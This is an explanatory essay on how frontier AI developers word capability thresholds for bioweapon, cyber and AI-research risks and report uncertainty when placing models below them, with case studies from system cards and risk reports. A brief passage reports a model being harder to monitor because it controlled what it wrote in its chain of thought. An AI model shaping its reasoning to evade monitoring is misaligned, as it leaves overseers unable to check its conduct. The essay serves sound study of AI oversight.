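# Reporting uncertainty about AI capability thresholds that no model is known to have crossed

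## Capability thresholds and the basic vocabulary of uncertainty

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which abilities in its models would call for which safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Two years later, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards or closer review. The most common thresholds cover help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research.

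Developers wrote these thresholds before the abilities they describe existed. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, called the policy an attempt to address risks that do not exist when the policy is written but could emerge rapidly. A developer that later places a model above or below a threshold is making a judgement that can be wrong.

The mechanism is an if-then commitment, which requires a developer to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain level of ability. For example, one "if" in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is an AI system that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The "then" is a package that Anthropic calls its ASL-3 protections (ASL stands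 for AI Safety Level). It includes classifiers (programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), access controls, a standing search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards), and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anthropic first activated the package in May 2025.

The "then" used to be a firmer commitment. Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3 separates what the company plans to do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. At the biological threshold just described, it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe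 by using or stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. Part of the response to a threshold is therefore now an argument whose quality readers have to judge, where earlier versions had a list of controls.

### How the three main frameworks name their thresholds

Anthropic also has a higher biological threshold, which covers novel weapons. The threshold for known weapons is called CB-1 and the one for novel weapons CB-2, though neither label appears in the policy. Two other thresholds cover the automation of research and misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

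OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as the kind that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as the kind that could open unprecedented new ones. A model at High must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while a model at Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, is in force. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise the framework, but no successor seems to have appeared yet.

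Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026), which also governs Google DeepMind's models, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google derives each one by identifying the foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow them. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google uses early-warning tests to check how close a model is to either kind of level. For the Critical levels, it also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to be triggered while there is still a margin, in case a model reaches the level before the next full assessment.

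Here are the biological thresholds side by side. "Uplift" is how much better a person performs with access to a model than with only the other available resources, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and deploying weapons with catastrophic potential | CB-2: the model can stand in for scarce world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could develop and deploy a novel weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
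| OpenAI | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle with no human involved |
| Google | Tracked: uplift to actors with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Critical: uplift to actors with low to medium resources, with additional expected harm at severe scale |

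Google and OpenAI use "Critical" for different levels of capability. Google's Critical level for biology concerns actors of modest means, which puts it nearer to CB-1 and to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. "Below Critical" therefore means something different for a Google model than for an OpenAI model. The developers also use different baselines. OpenAI's High threshold, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it, measures help against the tools available in 2021. Google compares with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's example for CB-2 is a world with only the best models of 2023. The wording of thresholds also changes over time, and Anthropic last revised CB-2 in May 2026.

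### Who decides, and where the decision appears

A threshold determination is a developer's stated conclusion on whether one of its own models has reached a threshold. At Anthropic, subject experts on the staff draft the risk assessment, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI makes recommendations and management decides. Google says "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not name that function. Laws and outside reviewers have begun to add external checks.

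Most determinations reach the public in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it summarized the model's system card in its *Safety overview* (2026). The overview covers the model's cybersecurity level, resistance to jailbreaks and behaviour in alignment tests. It also reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor because it was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought.

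A Risk Report has a wider scope than a system card, which follows a single release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. The report considers abilities, threats and safeguards together to estimate the overall risk. Anthropic must also discuss whether it believes its models have crossed any thresholds and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August states its main claims in terms of likelihood. In one heading, Anthropic says it is "unlikely" that the models have strong covert capabilities, and in another that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

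### Likelihood, confidence and related terms

A likelihood is the probability that a stated proposition is true. It can be expressed in words, such as "very unlikely", or as a number, as in "There is a 10% probability that this model is above CB-1." The proposition has to be definite enough to be true or false, because otherwise the probability has no clear meaning.

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how well evidence and expert agreement support a statement, including a statement of likelihood. Suppose two teams both estimate a likelihood of 10%. One spent an afternoon asking the model multiple-choice questions, while the other ran laboratory trials for a year and its experts agree on what the trials mean. The first team's evidence justifies low confidence in the estimate, and the second team's justifies much higher confidence.

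Everyday English uses "confident" for both high probability and strong evidence, and so do developers. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic 2026). Ruling out a threshold means concluding from evidence that the model has not reached it. It is not clear from that quotation alone whether the probability of a crossing had gone up, the evidence had become weaker, or both. Anthropic also described the necessary assessments as "more subjective than we would like", which suggests that weaker evidence was at least part of the difficulty.

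An interval is a range of values with a stated probability. If 100 novices attempt a laboratory task with a model's help and 30 succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate of such novices runs from about 22% to 40%. The method used to calculate it produces ranges that contain the true rate about 95 times in 100.

That interval covers only chance variation in which novices signed up and which of its possible answers the model gave. It leaves out epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, such as whether the task resembles the hard parts of making a weapon and whether the model would have helped more with better prompting. Testing 10,000 novices would shrink the interval to about one percentage point either side without resolving either question. Before a coin is tossed, the uncertainty is chance; once it has landed under someone's hand, the outcome is fixed and only knowledge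 is missing. A threshold determination is mostly like the covered coin. If the threshold is worded precisely enough, the model either has the ability or lacks it, and a 10% probability that it has the ability expresses how strongly the evidence supports that belief.

Judgements are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often they prove right. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 200 days, it should rain on about 20 of them. Threshold determinations provide much less evidence of calibration. Suppose a developer puts the probability of a crossing at 5% for each of ten models, and the ten cases are independent. If 5% is right, the chance that none of them crossed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the true probability is 20%, the chance is still 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The absence of a crossing in ten models is therefore only weak evidence that the developer's estimates are good.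 A forecaster also finds out whether it rained, whereas a developer may never learn that a model crossed the threshold.

### Testing for an ability that no model has had

As long as no model is known to have the CB-2 ability, a developer cannot check a test for it by running the test on a model that should trigger it. This is how an owner checks a smoke alarm, by exposing it to smoke and concluding that it is broken if it stays silent.

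A little arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Say that before testing, a developer thinks there is a 20% probability that its model is above the threshold. The test comes back negative. How far the probability should fall depends on two rates: how often the test is negative for models that lack the ability, and how often it is negative for models that have it, which is the miss rate. Suppose that models without the ability get a negative result 90% of the time. With a miss rate of 5%, the probability of a crossing falls to

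(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1.4%.

With a miss rate of 50%, it falls only to about 12%. These numbers are invented, but developers do have more evidence about one kind of error than the other. They can estimate how the test behaves on models without the ability by running it on old, weak models, but to measure the miss rate they would need models that have the ability. Developers do compare models' answers with those of human experts, who are a partial substitute. If leading virologists fail a test, it is a bad test. But a model may fail where an expert would pass for reasons that have little to do with biology, such as a poorly written prompt or a missing tool, and the experts' scores don't show how often that happens.

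Cybersecurity is now an exception. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was at the Critical level. By September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first model it had placed there. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that material from the benchmark had contaminated the results. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and while working on them Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. In expert-led assessments, Astra also discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

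Those who accept OpenAI's determination now have a model on which to try out a test for Critical cyber ability. Researchers are unlikely to get such a model for biology in the same way. A working exploit in a sealed test environment comes close to a full demonstration of the dangerous ability, at little risk to anyone. Nobody can responsibly complete a biological weapon to find out whether a model's help was good enough, so the evidence has to come from partial tasks and proxies.

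Anthropic describes its position as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. In such cases it has applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

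## What is claimed when a model is placed below a threshold

Anthropic described its "zone of ambiguity" to explain why part of its original plan had not worked. The company had hoped that thresholds would create agreement about AI risk. If a model became able to support the production of a biological weapon from start to finish, Anthropic would put its own safeguards in place and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026, however, it wrote that some models had clearly approached thresholds, but it remained substantially uncertain whether they had passed them. It had found the pre-set levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and the science of evaluation was too undeveloped to resolve the uncertainty. This weakened Anthropic's case for action by others.

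That account describes two separate problems. An ambiguous threshold is a problem of wording, which testing cannot fix, while immature science is a problem of missing knowledge, which testing might supply. To understand what a developer claims by placing a model below a threshold, a reader has to ask what the threshold's words mean, what the model can do, whether that ability would lead to harm, and whether better tools would soon change the answer.

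### The clarity test

Decision analysis, the systematic study of choices under uncertainty, uses the clarity test to check for unclear words. Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named the field, had analysts imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past, present and future but exercises no judgement. A proposition passes if the clairvoyant could say whether it is true without first asking what it means. "Petrol will be expensive next year" fails, but "The French government's published average price for unleaded petrol will be above €2 a litre on July 1" passes, or comes close enough.

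Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for known weapons, concerns models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 such people seriously try to make a particular weapon, and that 10 would succeed with ordinary resources and 25 with the model. Even a clairvoyant who knew this could not tell whether it counts as significant help, because success would be two and a half times as likely but 975 people would still fail. The clairvoyant would also have to ask how much time and money these people have, and what they would have used in place of the model, because Anthropic specifies a baseline for CB-2 but not for CB-1.

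The word "significantly" is vague, and would remain so even if all the facts were known. A probability that mixes this vagueness with ignorance, which more facts would remove, is hard to interpret. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that the model would add fewer than 10 successes per 1,000 people, a 30% chance that it would add 10 to 50, and a 10% chance that it would add more. Two colleagues could accept these estimates and still disagree about the likelihood of a crossing because they define "significantly" differently. One who takes it to mean more than 50 will put the likelihood at 10%, and one who takes it to mean at least 10 will put it at 40%.

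A developer could pick a number. Any number would be somewhat arbitrary, but other fields use such numbers. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a hiring process is suspect if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, point out that the 80% comes from legal precedent and tradition, and that no evidence shows it captures unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. Still, the rule allows two people with the same hiring records to reach the same answer.

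### Three versions of the AI research threshold

It is hard to write a proposition that passes. Anthropic, for example, has reworded its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026.

| Version | Test for accelerated research | What the clairvoyant would still ask |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Progress in the abilities of models, or in the output of researchers? |
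| 3.1 (April) | Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities that it would expect without significant AI help, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause | On what scale does one measure aggregate capabilities? How much is "substantial"? |
| 3.4 (July) | As in 3.1, but the rate must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI helped significantly, and further acceleration must seem likely, where 3.1 asked only that it could happen | The same questions, and how likely is "likely"? |

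Readers noticed the double meaning in version 3.0, and in April Anthropic confirmed that it meant the abilities of models. The two readings differ substantially. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so models improve as if developers had scaled them up ninefold. Two such years of progress in one would mean 9 × 9 = 81×. If researchers instead became twice as productive, computing power would still only triple. Even if their productivity doubled progress on algorithms, from 3× to 9×, the total would be 27×, or a year and a half of normal progress.

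The July change dealt with a different problem. Suppose the best sustained pace of progress before AI helped was 9× a year. Research has since become harder, so the pace without AI would now be 3×, but AI tools bring it back up to 9×. One year at 9× equals two years at 3×, so progress is running at double the rate it would have without AI. That satisfies the numerical part of version 3.1, even though progress is no faster than it was before AI helped. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because AI might only go on offsetting the slowdown. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

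Since version 3.1, the threshold is also met if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This second condition comes closer to passing the clarity test, because the clairvoyant would mainly need to know what counts as doing the same work.

The phrase "observes or expects" matters in practice. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes both documents and notes that both can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's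 research. In version 3.0 the threshold described something "a model" could do. Since April, the acceleration test has described the pace of progress, and the pace of Anthropic's research is disputed. A statement that a model is below this threshold therefore does not establish whether the company is.

### Ability, harm and time

Even a clearly worded claim about what a model can do depends on whether testers got it to show its full ability, through prompting, tools or further training. This process is called capability elicitation. In October 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before answering or taking the best of several attempts. It judged that it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

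By August 2026, better prompting was no longer the main need. Anthropic reported that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased internal model, than it had been in earlier reports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If every new model passes a test, the result can't show whether a model is just above the pass mark or far beyond it.

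Whether an ability leads to harm depends on people and safeguards as well as on the model. A novel weapon causes harm only if someone tries to make it, succeeds, and then someone releases it, on purpose or by accident. A model could meet CB-2 without any of this happening. A model below CB-2 could still add to the risk if it gave enough people a little help.

Anthropic has revised an estimate of risk for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had some 133 million exchanges there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A review found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic now rates the risk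 its models posed in February as "low", up from the "very low" it published at the time. The size of that change is unclear because there seems to be no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", as Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report. These ratings would therefore fail the clarity test too.

A claim that a model is below a threshold is incomplete unless it gives a date and says what improvements the developer has allowed for. The determination describes the model with the tools available at the time, and better tools could make it more capable without any change to the model itself. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer in scale so that tests would give warning before a model reached a threshold. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because nobody could predict with confidence how large the buffer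 should be, and asked instead for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results.

### Rewording the novel-weapons threshold

In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote CB-2, and the August Risk Report applied the new version. The February wording covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and deploy weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new wording covers only models that can "functionally substitute" for world-leading specialists.

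The new version does better on the clarity test. In footnotes, Anthropic explains that a "well-resourced" team has something like millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes, and that "a small number" of specialists means hundreds. Anthropic still does not specify how reliably the team has to succeed. A model that helps a great deal without replacing a specialist no longer counts, but the weapon now need only be comparable to COVID-19 in its effects, where before it had to be far worse.

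The narrowing affects the verdict. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concluded in August that its models fall short of the new threshold, even though they may give relevant threat actors significant uplift. Under the February wording, that possible uplift would have been a reason to think the models had crossed the threshold. It would not have settled the matter, given the higher bar for damage, but readers would have expected Anthropic to address it.

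Mowshowitz makes two objections. He thinks replacing a scarce expert is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about looking only at that path. He also objects that the written threshold no longer predicts what developers will do. An if-then commitment is meant to settle the developer's response before it has a release to hurry out and a reason to decide that this case "should not count". Mowshowitz now expects a developer whose model technically crosses a threshold, in a way that seems harmless, to change the threshold or find some way around it. He also expects developers to act as if a model had crossed when it is obviously dangerous but technically below the line, so he is not accusing them of recklessness.

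One argument for rewording thresholds is that people wrote them before they had seen the abilities described. Anthropic says it revised CB-2 to follow the threat it is worried about more closely. If a threshold doesn't match the threat, harmless models will cross it and dangerous ones may not. The changes to the AI research threshold support this argument, since a ban on rewording would have left two incompatible readings of version 3.0 in force. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the February rewrite, Anthropic employee Holden Karnofsky adds that the company could always revise its policy, although it was easy to get the impression that it was binding itself permanently. Mowshowitz concedes that if developers can never loosen a rule, they will never write a strict one, but he wants the bar for changes to be much higher, especially when a decision is pending.

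Much of this disagreement would go away if developers reported each determination under both the old and new wording for a while after changing a threshold. Readers could then see whether a model is below the threshold because it lacks the capability or because the developer changed the definition. Doing this for CB-2 would have had little downside for Anthropic, because the safeguards it plans at that threshold did not change.

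### Whether an unprecedented event can have a probability

Suppose a developer settles on clear words and then states that there is a 10% probability that its model is above the threshold. Some people object that such a number is meaningless, whatever the evidence. Their argument goes like this:

1. The probability of an event is the proportion of cases in which it happens, over a long series of similar cases.
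2. To estimate that proportion, one needs a record of such cases.
3. No model is known to have had the CB-2 ability, and each new model differs from the last, so there is no record.
4. Therefore nobody can estimate the probability that a new model has the ability, and the 10% is made up.

John Maynard Keynes similarly held in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability about matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead.

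The claim that there is no record is disputable, because earlier models have passed and failed many easier biology tasks. But the usual reply rejects the definition of probability in the first line. On the subjective view, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, a probability is a person's degree of belief given what that person knows. It doesn't require a series of cases, and the person's choices can reveal it. For example, an assessor could be offered a choice between two bets with the same prize. One wins if the model turns out to be above the threshold, and the other wins if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. If the assessor has no preference when exactly 10 balls are red, the assessor's probability that the model is above the threshold is 10%.

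Such beliefs have to be consistent with each other. Someone who gives 10% to "above" and 80% to "below" should be willing to sell a $1 bet on the first for 10 cents and a $1 bet on the second for 80 cents. One of the two bets must win, so this person takes in 90 cents and pays out a dollar whatever happens. The bets must also pass the clarity test, since nobody can settle a bet on whether a model "significantly" helps novices. The subjective view therefore allows probabilities for unprecedented events, but only if those events are clearly defined.

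It also leaves assessors a lot of freedom. An assessor who says 1% and 99% is as consistent as one who says 40% and 60%. Their estimates should converge as evidence accumulates, but for capability thresholds there may not be enough of it. In the earlier example of a test with a 50% miss rate, an assessor who started at 20% fell to about 12% after a negative result. One who starts at 5% should fall to about 3%, and one who starts at 50% only to about 36%. All three have reasoned correctly from the same test, yet the highest estimate is still more than ten times the lowest.

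### Ranges and the strength of knowledge

Many risk researchers conclude from cases like this that a single number implies too much knowledge. They accept that probability can express belief, but they want a report to show how little evidence may support that belief. One alternative is an imprecise probability, which is a range. Wilson and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who thinks the chance of a model producing inaccurate information is between 25% and 50%. The evaluator is claiming that inaccurate information is at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as heads in one toss, and nothing more exact. For the three assessors above, an honest joint report would be "between 3% and 36%".

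Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, has argued for years that assessors who give a range should also report the strength of the background knowledge behind it. He writes a probability as P(A | K), where A is the event and K is that knowledge, including the assessor's assumptions. A range depends on K just as a single number does. If K includes the assumption that success on written biology questions tracks success in a laboratory, and that assumption is false, the answer may lie outside the range.

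Roger Flage and Aven proposed criteria for this in 2009. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are very reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and the phenomena are well understood. It is weak if the assumptions greatly simplify matters, or data are missing or unreliable, or experts disagree, or the phenomena are poorly understood. One such failing is enough. By this standard the knowledge behind any present determination on CB-2 is weak, because no tester has data from a model known to have the ability. (The confidence scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, does a similar job.)

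"Weak" here describes how much anyone knows about the subject, so even a very good assessment can be called weak. Wilson and colleagues explain that a careful study with limited data may be much better work than one that has more data but hides its assumptions. This should make developers more willing to use the word. At present, readers have to infer that knowledge is weak from remarks such as Anthropic's that an assessment "is uncertain", which could describe a probability near 50% or one near 5% based on little evidence.

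The main complaint about ranges is that they can leave a decision unsettled. If a developer would strengthen its safeguards at a probability of 10%, a single figure always settles whether to do so, but a range from 3% to 36% does not. Defenders of ranges reply that the single figure of 12% settles it only because somebody started from an estimate of 20% rather than 5%, and that the people making the decision ought to know this. Those people then have to decide on other grounds, mainly how bad it would be to be wrong in each direction.

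## Ruling a capability out, and acting when it cannot be ruled out

Developers have mostly decided whether to act on a capability they cannot rule out without publishing a probability. When they are unsure whether a model has reached a biological threshold, they apply that threshold's safeguards and say they are doing so as a precaution. Readers can easily mistake this for the stronger claim that the model has crossed the threshold.

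### What each kind of report has to show

A developer can report that a model is below a threshold, that it is above it, or that it has not been shown to be below it. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer reports "below" if it estimates a probability under 5% that the model has crossed the threshold, and "above" if its estimate is over 95%. "Not shown to be below" then covers every probability from 5% to 95%, so it can describe a model that has probably crossed the threshold or one that probably hasn't.

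The burden of proof differs too. A developer that reports "below" has to show that the model lacks an ability, so every weakness in its testing counts against the claim, since the model might have done better with better prompts or more time. A developer that reports "above" has to show that the model has the ability, and that claim can be wrong if, for example, the test was too easy or the model had seen the answers in training. "Not shown to be below" requires no evidence of danger, only a gap in the argument for "below", so a developer can reach this result with a harmless model by testing it badly.

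Some common wording hides whether a developer has ruled a capability out. "We found no evidence that the model has crossed the threshold" sounds like a finding that the model is below it, but a developer that had run no tests could truthfully say the same.

A precautionary designation treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold because the developer cannot rule it out. It is a decision about safeguards and leaves open whether the model has in fact crossed the threshold. OpenAI settled that question for Astra's cyber abilities in under four weeks, but it has stayed open much longer in biology.

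### The designations of 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wrote that it had "not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required" for the model. But Opus 4 had done so much better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the key tests that the company "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 protections. It applied them as a "precautionary and provisional action", a label quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The action was provisional because Anthropic would continue testing and, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*, might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. Anthropic did rule out the need for still stronger protections, so it judged the model to be below the next threshold while leaving the ASL-3 question unresolved.

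Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 covers several biology tests, including virology tasks, red-teaming (in which experts probe the model for dangerous help) and a trial of how much the model helps people plan to acquire a bioweapon. The primer *Claude 4* reports that the control group in that trial averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. This estimate was below the limit for acceptable risk, which was 2.8 times, but each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points either way. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4.

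Anthropic judged the model's uplift of 2.53 "sufficiently close" to the bar that it could not rule out a crossing. If the burden had been on showing that the model was above the bar, the same result would have supported treating it as below the bar. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.70, on the same day without the ASL-3 protections.

OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a browser and other tools on its own. OpenAI tested it mainly with written questions and problems, such as long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat and problems in virology and laboratory protocols. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, saying that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".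 Three weeks later it used the same words for the reasoning version of GPT-5. A lack of definitive evidence means only that OpenAI was not reporting "above", and is compatible with either a 10% or a 90% probability that the model had crossed the threshold.

In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends longer on hard problems, had reached the early-warning alert threshold for Google's CBRN level. Google said that it needed further research to establish whether the model had reached the level itself, and that it was adding mitigations as a precaution. Since the alert threshold comes before the level, reaching it doesn't show that a model has reached the level, but it does mean that the old argument for concluding that the model is below the level is no longer enough.

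By late 2025, it had also become difficult to rule out the next higher capability threshold. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.5 at ASL-3 that November, which Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called "a non-trivial decision".

### Mythos 5.1: one model, two thresholds

In 2026 the precaution at the lower threshold became routine. Anthropic wrote in July that it treats Claude Opus 5 "as having CB-1 capabilities", and it deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same basis.

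Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is less consistent. In the executive summary, Anthropic writes "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", which places the model "above" the threshold. Later, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and concludes from its automated tests that this model "may cross" it. Someone who read only the summary would think Anthropic had settled a question that the rest of the document leaves open.

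The results of those tests were mixed. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where experts average 0.221. On a test of designing DNA fragments that get past gene-synthesis companies' screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this last test is good evidence of whether the designs would work, and plans to drop it. None of these tests involved novices working in a laboratory, unlike the study by Hong and colleagues (2026), which used 153 novices and models from mid-2025.

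Anthropic is firmer about the higher threshold, stating, "We have determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold." It holds this judgement "with some uncertainty", and the automated tests did little to support it. In one test, the model had to work out from a small set of measurements how RNA sequences relate to an unknown function, and then design better sequences. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the same task to 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology, and Mythos 5.1 matched the best of them. Anthropic describes this ability as "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel biological sequences. Failing the test would therefore have been good evidence that the model was below the threshold, but because it passed, the question has to be settled by other evidence.

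That evidence came mostly from experts, who rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, which is directly relevant to a threshold about replacing world-leading specialists. But the three chemists disagreed so much that a fourth might easily have changed the overall assessment.

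Anthropic also ran an exercise in which five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop fungus. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This points towards CB-2 because it suggests that the model can make up for much of a lack of specialist knowledge. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only five teams and a plant pathologist with a PhD is far from being one of a few hundred world-leading experts.

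Anthropic bases its judgment of "below" on weaknesses it considers disqualifying. The model recombined published ideas but rarely had new ones. It went along with weak questions, produced overly optimistic plans, and sometimes misreported earlier papers' findings. The red-teamers used a "helpful-only" variant, trained without the usual refusals, and Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses were somewhat worse in that variant than in the released model. Anthropic says this modestly lowers its confidence, which is appropriate because testing a weaker variant could make the released model seem less capable than it is.

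An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model is unlikely to have crossed the threshold but finds the evidence weak. It notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important evaluations. It also estimates that the people who did the RNA task had two to ten times the resources of the model, which was limited to a million tokens (pieces of text), worth about $50. A higher limit might have raised the model's score.

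Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 but still restricted its help with dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve medicine or weapons. It had done the same for Mythos 5. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* uses the Mythos 5 case to argue that developers now make many of their real decisions in a grey area, before a model has clearly crossed a threshold. The essay proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to weapon-making a model has reduced. These levels would at least explain why one model gets more safeguards than another when both are below the same red line.

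### Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.2 and the missing number

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 classified the model by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wrote that "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities" but "not CB-2 capabilities", because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. Anthropic applied the same expanded safeguards. The comparison is reasonable, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier determination. Modest changes can also accumulate across releases. If each of five releases raised the probability that the threshold had been crossed by three percentage points, the probability would rise by 15 points without any single release looking alarming.

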